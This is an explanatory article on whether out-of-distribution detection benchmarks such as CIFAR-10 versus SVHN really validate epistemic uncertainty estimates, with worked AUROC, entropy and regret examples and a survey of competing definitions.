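# Whether out-of-distribution detection benchmarks validate epistemic uncertainty estimates

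## How the benchmark works and what it is taken to show

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. It does this even for pictures that belong to none of the classes, and it can give a wrong answer a very high probability. Researchers therefore also want an uncertainty score, a number for each input that can be used to rank inputs from certain to uncertain. Many of the scores they have proposed over the past decade are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned and that more data could reduce.

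Epistemic uncertainty scores are hard to check directly because no dataset records how uncertain a given network should be about a given image. Researchers commonly test them with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead. They train the network on one set of images, show it images from a different source, and see whether the score rises. If it does, they take this as evidence that the score measures epistemic uncertainty. Researchers now disagree about whether the test supports that conclusion.

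### What the network outputs

Much of this literature uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (cats, dogs, ships, trucks and so on), with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 held out for testing. For each image a CIFAR-10 classifier computes ten raw numbers called logits, one per class, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function. If z_k is the logit for class k, then

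p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose a classifier has three classes, with logits 4, 1 and 0. The softmax probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%. Increasing the first logit from 4 to 6 raises its probability above 99%, so modest differences between logits are enough to produce near-certainty. Because the probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, the classifier also cannot answer "none of these". *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, given random noise, assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it picked.

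A classifier's probabilities can be spread out because of the image or because of the network. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) shows a CIFAR-10 image of an animal in an odd pose, on which human annotators split their votes between dog and cat. More photographs of the same kind would not settle which it is, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome itself. Another image shows a ship out of the water in a dock, which the classifier gets wrong because the setting is unusual. More photographs of docked ships would presumably help, so the uncertainty there is epistemic. Total uncertainty is the two together.

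### The protocol and its two numbers

The typical test sets CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Both consist of 32 by 32 pixel colour images, so a CIFAR-10 network can process SVHN images unaltered. The researcher trains the network on the CIFAR-10 training images, then computes the uncertainty score for two groups of images the network has not seen. The held-out CIFAR-10 images are in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same source as the training data, and the SVHN images are OOD. The benchmark measures how well the score separates the two groups. This measurement does not use class labels, so it does not matter that the network assigns every house number to a CIFAR-10 class such as frog or truck.

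Most papers report the separation as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs scoring above a threshold against the share of ID inputs scoring above it, as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input, so it is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation.

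For example, suppose four ID images have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD images have scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. There are 16 ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The OOD images at 0.7 and 0.8 score higher than all four ID images, and those at 0.4 and 0.5 each score higher than three. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

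The second common metric is FPR95, the false positive rate when the detector's threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs. A false positive here is an OOD input accepted as ID. With only four ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold must be 0.6. The OOD images at 0.4 and 0.5 fall below it, so FPR95 is 0.5. The same eight scores look good on the first metric and poor on FPR95 because one ID image with a high score raises the threshold.

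Both numbers depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't show whether the size of the uncertainty is right. Dividing all eight scores by a thousand, or squaring them, leaves the AUROC at 0.875 and the FPR95 at 0.5. A method whose scores run from 0.0001 to 0.0008 can therefore get the same result as one whose scores run from 0.1 to 0.8, although a user who took the smaller scores at face value would conclude that the network is rarely uncertain.

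AUROC also doesn't depend on the order of scores within each group, which is strange for a test of whether a score identifies what a model doesn't know. It compares scores only across groups, so it stays the same if the images at 0.1 and 0.3 trade scores. A score could rank the docked ship as the most familiar image in the CIFAR-10 test set without changing the AUROC, provided that another CIFAR-10 image took the ship's old score.

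Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that AUROC ignores how common foreign inputs are, which makes it less than ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If one image in a thousand is foreign, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images produces about fifty false alarms for every correct detection, even if it catches every foreign image. They therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of foreign inputs.

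### The methods and where the habit came from

Three methods appear in nearly every comparison. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. It uses the probability that an ordinary trained network assigns to its top class, and treats a low value as a sign that the input may be out of distribution. It needs no extra training or second model.

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each training pass, and engineers normally turn it off when they use the trained network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, kept it on after training. They ran the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and used the spread of the outputs as a measure of the model's uncertainty. They argued on theoretical grounds that this method, called Monte Carlo dropout,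 approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a distribution over plausible models (the posterior), whereas ordinary training keeps a single model. They found that about ten passes were enough for a reasonable estimate.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) built a deep ensemble by training several networks, five by default, on the same data and averaging their probabilities. Each network started from different random weights and was trained on the data in a different random order. Where the networks disagree, the training data have not determined the answer, and researchers treat the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. They most often measure it with mutual information, the part of the averaged prediction's entropy that comes from disagreement among the networks.

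The first of these methods was introduced without the foreign-dataset test. In their classification experiment, Gal and Ghahramani instead rotated a single image of the digit 1 through twelve positions. The network's answer changed from 1 to 5 to 7, and near the middle of the sequence the outputs of a hundred passes varied so widely that its answer of 5 could not be trusted. The experiment produced no score.

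Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the benchmark's scoring in October 2016. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with reusing existing datasets for it, whereas earlier work on anomaly detection often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes and 97% against random noise. Their out-of-distribution sets did not include SVHN. They proposed standard tasks and a baseline detector for others to improve on. They did not offer the result as evidence that the softmax probability measures epistemic uncertainty, and they warned that this probability is a poor guide to confidence when read on its own.

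The deep ensembles paper, which came out two months later, more plainly treats detection as validation. Because the true uncertainty is usually not available for comparison, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used two substitutes. They measured calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, and they tested the networks on a different dataset, where they expected high uncertainty because the inputs lie far from the training data. They trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 (the reverse of the direction described above), and trained on ImageNet's dogs and tested on its other categories. They presented the results as histograms and did not report AUROC. As they added networks to the ensemble, the entropy on unknown classes rose much faster than it did for Monte Carlo dropout, which stayed confident on some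 of the letters.

The histograms in that experiment show the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty rather than epistemic uncertainty alone. Researchers now commonly combine the AUROC from the first paper with the interpretation from the second, and usually apply both to a score that is meant to be purely epistemic.

### The practice in 2026

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods, along with a benchmark of those methods. They describe OOD detection as "most commonly used as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty", since an input from a distribution that the model has never seen is the prototypical case of ignorance. Their OOD test uses ImageNet as the in-distribution data instead of the much smaller CIFAR-10, and includes OOD datasets both similar and dissimilar to ImageNet. Evidential models,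 which train a single network to output its own second-order uncertainty, were among the worst performers. The paper counts this as further evidence for earlier doubts about whether such models represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, taking low AUROC as a sign of poor epistemic uncertainty estimates.

In the decalibration paper, Hofman and colleagues call strong OOD detection "an indication of a good epistemic uncertainty representation". Their method produces credal sets, which are sets of plausible probability distributions rather than a single one, and its epistemic score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the method scored slightly below rivals that need as many as ten trained models, which they present as a good tradeoff between accuracy and computation. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for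 Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build the expectation into the design, writing that a credal set should be sensitive to out-of-distribution inputs.

*Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger et al., 2023) supports a new method for estimating epistemic uncertainty by reporting that it placed in the top three in every configuration of an OOD benchmark with more than thirty competitors. Manchingal's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), compares her network's uncertainty on CIFAR-10 with its uncertainty on SVHN and one other OOD dataset, and lists better OOD detection among the network's main advantages.

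The benchmark persists mostly for practical reasons. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the usual epistemic scores are estimates of regret, which is a model's expected loss on an input minus the loss of the best possible predictor. Computing the true regret requires the true class probabilities for each image, but an ordinary dataset has only one label per image. The benchmark instead uses foreign datasets, which are free to download.

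### The inference in four premises

Authors reason roughly that because score A separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN better than score B does, A is the better estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This inference requires four premises.

1. A good epistemic estimate is higher on inputs from another source than on inputs from the training source.
2. The datasets in the test represent such inputs.
3. The separation comes from epistemic uncertainty and from nothing else.
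4. The order of the methods on this test holds for other shifts and other uses.

The probly paper states the first premise almost word for word. For some authors the premise is nearly true by definition. De Mathelin and colleagues, for example, define epistemic uncertainty to include the uncertainty due to having no observations outside the training domain. But the premise can fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that a Bayesian model's epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID training data accumulate, while OOD images remain just as far from the training distribution. De Mathelin and colleagues in effect reply that, if the networks are flexible enough, uncertainty outside the training domain can stay large however much ID data there is. The disagreement depends on how much freedom the model has where it has no data.

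The "other source" in the second premise can be similar to the training data or very different from it. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and got an AUROC of 80% against tweets but only 61% against weblogs, which read more like newspapers. In the ensemble experiment with digits and letters, the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so their agreement is hard to call a defect. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) makes the general point that the way researchers construct the OOD examples shapes the task itself. A result that uses SVHN as the OOD set therefore depends partly on that choice.

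The softmax baseline casts more doubt on the third premise than on the others. A single network with a softmax output has no way to represent uncertainty about its own parameters, yet it reached AUROCs of 95% and 97% in the 2016 experiments. Its probabilities may still reflect some epistemic uncertainty, or CIFAR-10 and the foreign images may differ in ways that a score can detect without measuring epistemic uncertainty. The AUROC cannot distinguish between these explanations. Paplhám and colleagues add that the ideal score for this task is the density ratio, which is how likely an input is under the foreign distribution divided by how likely it is under the training distribution, and that this ratio does not depend on the classifier's own errors.

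Most readers rely on the fourth premise without noticing it, because they consult a benchmark to choose a method for a different task. In the probly benchmark, a single ordinary network is highly competitive at selective prediction, where a model abstains on its most uncertain inputs, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting dissimilar images from other datasets. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on several tasks and found that some ranked best on one criterion and worst on another. Someone who picks a method by its AUROC against SVHN, then uses it to decide which medical scans to send to a doctor, is assuming that rankings agree across tasks, and these experiments did not find such agreement.

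## Definitions of epistemic uncertainty

Whether the SVHN test validates a score depends on what the score should estimate. If a paper doesn't state this, the proxy task can become an implicit definition of epistemic uncertainty instead of a test of how well a method estimates it, as Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. Three explicit definitions are in use: disagreement among models that remain plausible given the data, regret, and posterior risk. For an ideal Bayesian learner, disagreement and posterior risk are equal, and regret equals them on average, but for real networks they can differ widely.

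### The standard account

Most later papers start from Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), which contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary can resolve it. The uncertainty about the flip is aleatoric because nothing short of computing the coin's whole trajectory could resolve it in advance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the difference may not matter to a system that has to answer at once, but it matters when the system can decline to answer or collect more data.

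Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021) trace the uncertainty of a prediction to three sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in outcomes that remains even when the true probabilities are known. Model uncertainty arises because the chosen family of models may not contain the best possible predictor, as when someone fits straight lines to a curve. Approximation uncertainty arises because the training data are finite, so the trained model is only an estimate of the best member of its family. Model and approximation uncertainty are both epistemic.

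Uncertainty is epistemic if more information could reduce it and aleatoric otherwise, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves find this criterion blurry. Suppose two classes overlap on the one feature that a dataset records. More examples with only that feature will never separate the classes, but recording a second feature might. Similarly, a second photograph from another angle would probably show whether the animal that split annotators was a dog or a cat. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) states that reducibility depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

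### Disagreement among plausible models

The commonest formal definition uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. In bits it is −Σ p log₂ p, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 and a certain outcome has 0. Let θ stand for one of the models that remain plausible after training on data D. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits exactly into two terms:

H(Y | x, D) = E_θ[H(Y | x, θ)] + I(Y; θ | x, D).

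The left side is total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average of each model's entropy. Researchers read it as aleatoric because, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, fixing one model essentially removes the epistemic uncertainty, and the remaining spread is randomness as that model describes it. The last term, the mutual information between the label and the model, is the epistemic term. It measures how much one would learn about the label by finding out which model is right.

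The table shows three cases with two equally plausible models that classify pictures as cat or dog. Each pair of probabilities lists cat first, and the last three columns are in bits.

| Picture | Model A | Model B | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An animal on which the models conflict | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| An animal that neither model can place | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
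| An airplane | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same averaged prediction and therefore the same total entropy, but they differ in mutual information. The main appeal of the decomposition is that it can distinguish such cases.

Both models confidently classify the airplane as a cat, perhaps because it shares some feature with the training cats, so there is almost no uncertainty of either kind. The mutual information for these two models is exactly zero. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between models, a score can therefore estimate it perfectly and still fail to flag the airplane as OOD. An OOD benchmark would penalize that score even though the estimate is correct. Real posteriors contain many more than two models, and some of them might disagree about an airplane.

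*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) raises a different objection, that mutual information measures divergence between models and not ignorance. In the second row, both models may have learned from thousands of similar pictures that cats and dogs are equally common among them, or they may have learned nothing and output 50% by default, and the decomposition is the same in both cases. A Bayesian can answer that a learner who knows nothing should hold many conflicting models, not two that agree. But even then the result is odd. If a learner has never seen a particular coin tossed and considers every bias equally likely, from always tails to always heads, the total entropy for the next toss is 1 bit, of which only 0.28 is mutual information. The formula attributes the other 72% of the uncertainty to chance, although the learner knows nothing about the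 coin.

Mutual information also conflicts with the idea that epistemic uncertainty is what more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example that has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair coin that is flipped once. At input 1, the label always equals the result of that flip. At input 0, each label is an independent coin flip, and every training example is at input 0. Predicting the label at input 1 involves 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it mutual information because the hidden coin determines the label. This uncertainty stays at 1 bit however many training examples are added at input 0, although a single label from input 1 would remove it.

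The natural defence is that some data could in principle reduce this uncertainty, even if more of the same would not. Young replies that this abandons the definition, because reducibility then depends on where the new data come from. Researchers who validate an estimator by showing that its estimates shrink as the training set grows assume that the added data come from the same source. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source removes and a part that only data from a different source removes. The construction is artificial, since even one training example in a million from input 1 would eventually reduce the uncertainty, though only after about a million examples. The extreme case is more realistic for an OOD benchmark, since the ten classes of CIFAR-10 include no house numbers.

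So far the plausible models have come from an exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a large network. In practice researchers use a substitute such as a deep ensemble, whose disagreement need not match the posterior's. Young analyses networks that fit their training set exactly, the setting closest to an ordinary deep ensemble, and derives a formula for the ensemble's variance at a new input. This variance is randomness left over from the initial weights, and a training setting determines its scale. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance everywhere, even though the data and the truth stay the same. AUROC would not change, because it does not depend on scale.

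### Regret

The regret that Paplhám and colleagues take as their target is, at an input x,

regret(x) = E[ℓ(prediction, y)] − E[ℓ(best prediction, y)],

where ℓ is the loss and both averages run over the true class probabilities for x. The best prediction is the one that someone who knew those probabilities would make. Its own expected loss is the aleatoric part.

Log loss penalises a forecast by −log of the probability it gave to the class that occurs. Under this loss, if p is the true distribution and q the network's, the regret is Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p. It is zero only when q equals p.

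A learner does not know p, but a Bayesian learner can compute its average regret over the posterior, which equals the mutual information. The learner predicts with q, the posterior average of the models' predictions p_θ. If model θ is true, the learner's expected loss is −Σ p_θ log q, and the best possible loss is the entropy of p_θ. Because the p_θ average to q, the learner's expected loss averaged over θ is the entropy of q, which is the total entropy. The best possible loss averaged over θ is the expected entropy. The difference between these two averages is the mutual information.

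The average regret for the conflicting cat–dog models is easy to check. If the true distribution is (0.9, 0.1) and the learner predicts (0.5, 0.5), the regret is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. By symmetry, the regret is the same if the other model is true, so the average is 0.53 bits, as in the table.

When a learner estimates a number under squared loss, it predicts the posterior mean. If model θ is true, the learner's regret is the squared distance between θ's prediction and that mean. The average of this regret over the posterior is the variance of the models' predictions, which is the other popular epistemic score.

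Both equalities hold for an exact Bayesian predictor whose assumptions match the process that generated the data, under the matching loss. Suppose two equally plausible models give the probabilities of cat and not cat as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). Their mutual information is about 0.09 bits. But if the user needs only a label, and every wrong label is equally bad, cat is the best choice under both models. Learning which model is right would not change that choice, so the expected regret under that loss is zero.

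Regret is also defined only when true class probabilities exist. The airplane has no true probabilities over the classes cat and dog, so regret is not well defined for it or for similar foreign images. A researcher can still define regret for a blurred cat or a cat in an unusual place, because the training classes apply.

### Posterior risk

Regret depends on a single truth that the learner never observes, so a predictor that guesses in a region without data and happens to be right has zero regret, even though nothing in its training supported the guess. Disagreement, by contrast, misses any error that all the models share. Wizgall and colleagues propose posterior risk to cover both cases.

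The definition needs a reference posterior, meaning the distribution over true functions that remain plausible given the training sample. The process that generated the data determines it, whatever network the researcher happens to train. Posterior risk is the expected loss of the deployed predictor, averaged over those plausible functions and over the outcomes that each of them implies. Under squared loss it has three terms:

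posterior risk = expected noise + variance of the plausible truths + (deployed prediction − mean of the plausible truths)².

The noise term is aleatoric. The other two terms together are epistemic, and Wizgall and colleagues call the last one the deployment gap. When the predictor's posterior matches the reference posterior and the predictor outputs the posterior mean, the deployment gap is zero and the epistemic part reduces to the familiar variance.

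Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give very different values when a model is underfit. Suppose an ensemble of straight lines is fitted to a large sample from a sharply curved function. Near the peak of the curve, every line predicts about 2, with a variance of 0.01 between lines, but the data show that the truth is near 5, with a variance of 0.1. Epistemic uncertainty is 0.01 if defined as disagreement between the lines, and 0.1 + 3², or 9.1, if defined as posterior risk. The ensemble misses what Hüllermeier and Waegeman call model uncertainty, because all its members come from the same inadequate family.

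A deployed predictor can be right by luck in a region with no training data. Suppose the plausible true values there have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, the predictor outputs 1, and the true value happens to be 1. The regret is zero, but the epistemic part of the posterior risk is 4 + 1² = 5, because the training sample gave no reason to expect a match. A user choosing which predictions to send for review would want to include this one.

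Lucky and unlucky guesses tend to balance out over a large test set, so average regret is still informative. But luck distorts the ranking of individual inputs, which is what most of these benchmarks evaluate.

Computing posterior risk requires a reference posterior, which nobody can compute for CIFAR-10 because the distribution over true functions is unknown. Wizgall and colleagues propose posterior risk as a standard for evaluating estimators, and they apply it to data whose labels they generated from a known prior. They acknowledge that the resulting targets depend on the prior they chose.

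### Whether two terms are enough

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the two-way split is itself the problem. Researchers use the two terms to cover how uncertain a model's predictions are, how much that uncertainty would change with more data, how accurate the model is, and how noisy the data are. "Aleatoric" has been used for the noise in the training data, the noise in the evaluation data, the expected entropy in the formula above, and the entropy that would remain after infinite data. "Epistemic" can mean the spread of the model's parameters, but networks with different weights may make identical predictions, in which case the spread does not measure uncertainty about the prediction. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, published in ICLR Blogposts, similarly argues that popular definitions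 of the two terms directly contradict each other.

Kendall and Gal claimed in an influential 2017 paper that epistemic uncertainty rises for inputs outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. Bickford Smith and colleagues list this claim among the misleading implications of the standard view. For the airplane in the table, neither kind of uncertainty rises.

Their alternative defines uncertainty in terms of a decision, where someone must choose an action a before learning an unknown z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) describes the consequences. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under the model's beliefs about z, and that expected loss is the uncertainty. With squared loss, the uncertainty is the variance of the beliefs, and with log loss it is their entropy. If the action is to name a class, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the uncertainty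 is one minus the top probability, which ranks images exactly as the maximum softmax baseline does. On this view, no uncertainty score is best in general, because people facing different decisions should use different scores.

The reducible part of a model's uncertainty is how far that uncertainty is expected to fall once the model has learned from infinitely many new data points, and the rest is irreducible. Calculating the reducible part requires a loss, a learning method and a policy for gathering data, but not a distribution over models, so the definition applies to a single network too. It also handles Young's construction, where the reducible part is zero if the policy keeps sampling input 0 and one bit if it includes input 1.

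Mutual information is then an estimate of this long-run reduction, and often a poor one. If the unfamiliar coin is fair, no number of tosses will lower the entropy of the next one, so the true reduction is 0 bits. If it always lands heads, the true reduction is 1 bit. The mutual information is 0.28 bits in both cases, which is the right average over all the coins the learner considers possible but wrong for almost any particular coin. In simulations with a fair coin and with normally distributed data, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that this error was large after few observations and disappeared as observations accumulated. The error is presumably largest for unfamiliar inputs.

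Defenders of the split accept much of this. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) agree that the loss should come first and use it to derive the two terms. They imagine outcomes drawn from the model's own beliefs and score the true distribution as if it were a forecast of them. Averaged over plausible models, that score splits into a bias, a variance and an entropy. With log loss, the variance is the mutual information and the entropy is the expected entropy, which gives the classic formula. Other losses give other published measures. On their account, the rival measures are compatible because each is the right pair of terms for its own loss. They also report that Sale and colleagues defend the distinction in a 2026 paper and blame its problems on the limits of current mathematical frameworks.

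This answers the objection that the choice of measure is arbitrary. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the measures can be badly wrong, because the variance and the entropy come from the model alone. The bias does involve the truth, but Alamri and colleagues concede that one generally cannot compute it. In the straight-line example, nearly all of the error would be bias. Alamri and colleagues keep bias separate from epistemic uncertainty, whereas Wizgall and colleagues count the corresponding gap as epistemic. The two groups would therefore judge the same underfit model in opposite ways, even though both keep the distinction.

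Paplhám and colleagues make a narrow case for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They consider a system that may abstain and must limit its risk, its regret or both while answering as many inputs as possible. They prove that the best rule always ranks inputs by a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic terms, with weights that depend on the limits, so abstention requires only those two terms. The theorem does not cover out-of-distribution detection, where the ideal score is a density ratio that a weighted sum of the two terms generally cannot reproduce.

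## What out-of-distribution detection asks

A perfect epistemic estimate would not, in general, rank inputs in the same order as a perfect detector. This counts against the first premise, that a good epistemic estimate is higher on out-of-distribution inputs.

### The best possible detector

Suppose a detector may flag only a small share of the ID images by mistake. Flagging a kind of image uses more of that allowance the more common the kind is in the training source, and catches more foreign images the more common it is in the foreign set. The table gives invented shares for four kinds of image.

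| Kind of image | Share of ID images | Share of foreign images | Foreign share / ID share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal on grass | 60% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Vehicle on a road | 35% | 4% | 0.11 |
| Blurred close-up | 4% | 35% | 8.75 |
| Digits on a wall | 1% | 60% | 60 |

With an allowance of 1%, the detector should flag the digits, which catches 60% of the foreign images. With 5%, it can also flag the blurred close-ups and catch 95%. Using the extra 4% on vehicles instead would catch less than half a percent more. The detector should therefore flag images in order of the last column, the density ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), starting with the highest.

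Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other rule does better. Let R be the set of images whose ratio exceeds some threshold τ, and let S be any other set that causes no more false alarms than R. Images in both sets count equally for both, so only the remaining images matter. The share of foreign images that fall only in R is more than τ times the share of ID images that do, while for images only in S it is at most τ times. The images only in S also cause no more false alarms than those only in R, so S cannot catch more foreign images than R.

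This holds at every threshold, so the density ratio gives the highest possible AUROC and the lowest possible FPR95. Paplhám and colleagues use the lemma to make this point, and add that weighting the two kinds of error differently changes only the threshold. If a false alarm counts twice as much as a miss, the detector should flag an image when its ratio exceeds 2. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection*, also treat the ratio as the principled method for this task.

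The ratio doesn't depend on the labels, the loss or the network. Merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into "animal" and "vehicle" would leave the best detector of SVHN images unchanged, but it would change the classifier's epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the label. For example, a network that is uncertain whether the docked ship is a ship or a truck might be certain that it is a vehicle.

The ratio depends on the foreign dataset, but epistemic uncertainty does not. A photograph of a truck with a large number painted on its side probably has a higher ratio against SVHN than against a set of landscapes. An uncertainty score computed from the network and its training data is the same for the truck in both cases, so it generally cannot reproduce the best ranking for both foreign sets.

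### An example where everything is known

The premise looks most plausible when the out-of-distribution inputs are spread evenly over all the inputs the model might receive. The density ratio is then high wherever training data are sparse, and the model's epistemic uncertainty should be high there too. Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem of this kind, in which each input is a number between 0.01 and 1 and its label is the height of a curve at that point plus noise.

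They gave the problem three regions. Near the left end, the curve oscillates fast and the labels have little noise, with a variance of about 0.001. On the right, the noise variance rises to about 4. Around 0.4, they cut the training density to 2% of its normal value. They then fitted a Bayesian model to 50 training points, using a family of models that contains the true curve, so a poor choice of family cannot explain any of the results. Since they knew the curve, the noise and the densities, they could compute the best score for each task exactly and mark the 20% of inputs it ranks highest.

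Selective prediction rejects the noisy region on the right, where the expected loss is highest. Minimising regret rejects inputs where the fitted curve is wrong. The density ratio flags inputs where training points are sparse. Paplhám and colleagues measured the overlap between these selections with the Jaccard index, the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was at most 0.01 between selective prediction and the density ratio, and at most 0.35 between the density ratio and regret. For two selections of equal size, an index of 0.35 means that about half of each lies in the other.

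The same limit of 0.35 applies to mutual information, which they computed from the exact posterior. So even under these ideal conditions, the most common epistemic score shares at most about half of its top inputs with the perfect detector. This is partly because the formula for mutual information in this problem divides the spread of the plausible models' predictions by the noise variance. A gap in the data therefore raises mutual information less where the labels are noisy, whereas the density ratio does not depend on the noise.

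Paplhám and colleagues designed the problem to make the tasks differ, so it cannot show how much they differ on photographs. The design may also account for some of the remaining overlap. The training density increases from left to right, so training points are also scarce at the left end, where the curve is hardest to fit.

### Confident predictions on foreign images

For image classifiers, the best-known form of the argument is in *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Its central example is a cat–dog classifier that confidently misclassifies an airplane. Such a classifier needs to learn only the features that separate cats from dogs, so Li and colleagues see no simple fix. They argue that a classifier's outputs reflect uncertainty about which known label applies, and that researchers mistake this for uncertainty about whether the image comes from another distribution.

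Their extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, shows this happening in small networks. One network, trained on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had on real trucks. Another, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, classified those three classes with 95% accuracy. Its features are the numbers in the last hidden layer, from which it computes its logits, and the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance got an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, barely above chance. This detector measures the distance to the nearest class in feature space, allowing for how widely the training features spread in each direction.

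Li and colleagues found the opposite failure, high uncertainty on ID inputs, in ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Many ImageNet photographs show several things, so more than one label is valid. They used human annotations to pick out these images and measured how well scores computed from the logits separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the 1,000. The AUROC was only about 0.6, because images with several valid labels also get high uncertainty scores.

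This result counts against the maximum softmax probability and similar scores, which measure total uncertainty. It counts much less against a score meant to be purely epistemic, since doubt between two valid labels is aleatoric and such a score should exclude it. Confidence on out-of-distribution images is harder to excuse this way. On the "striped" class of a texture dataset, every logit score Li and colleagues tried performed at about chance, because the networks were as confident on stripes as on ImageNet photographs.

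They also measured how common the problem is. Across fourteen ImageNet models and three foreign sets (ImageNet-OOD, the textures, and iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals), the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The other three logit scores also averaged above 60%. Larger models did better, but their FPR95 was still high. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score's FPR95 was 83% for ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% for the largest model, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images collected from across the internet.

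Their language experiment used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on that dataset. Against SNLI, a similar dataset whose sentences come from image captions, every logit score had an FPR95 of 0.95 or slightly more. A random score would get 0.95, so the logit scores carried no information at that threshold. Against QNLI, which uses questions about Wikipedia text, the paper's text gives an FPR95 above 0.92, but its table has values between 0.83 and 0.88.

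SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so a network that has learned what entailment is may be confident about SNLI's captions because it classifies them correctly. If so, the result is bad for detection but is not evidence against the uncertainty estimate.

Some of the failure might come from the particular scores rather than the networks. To find out how much, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate the features of ID images from those of foreign images. Ordinary detectors don't have the foreign images to learn from. Li and colleagues take one minus the oracle's AUROC as the error that no feature-based method can remove, and for ViT-G/14 on ImageNet-OOD it was over 5%. Calling this error irreducible is a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better. But the best of the six practical methods they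 compared always scored below the oracle.

Much of the gap between the oracle and the practical methods came from features that don't help. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in feature space that best separate ID images from one foreign set raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But for one vision transformer, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of the textures and of iNaturalist. This is expected from the density ratio, because each foreign set has its own best detector. The training data alone don't determine which one a user will need.

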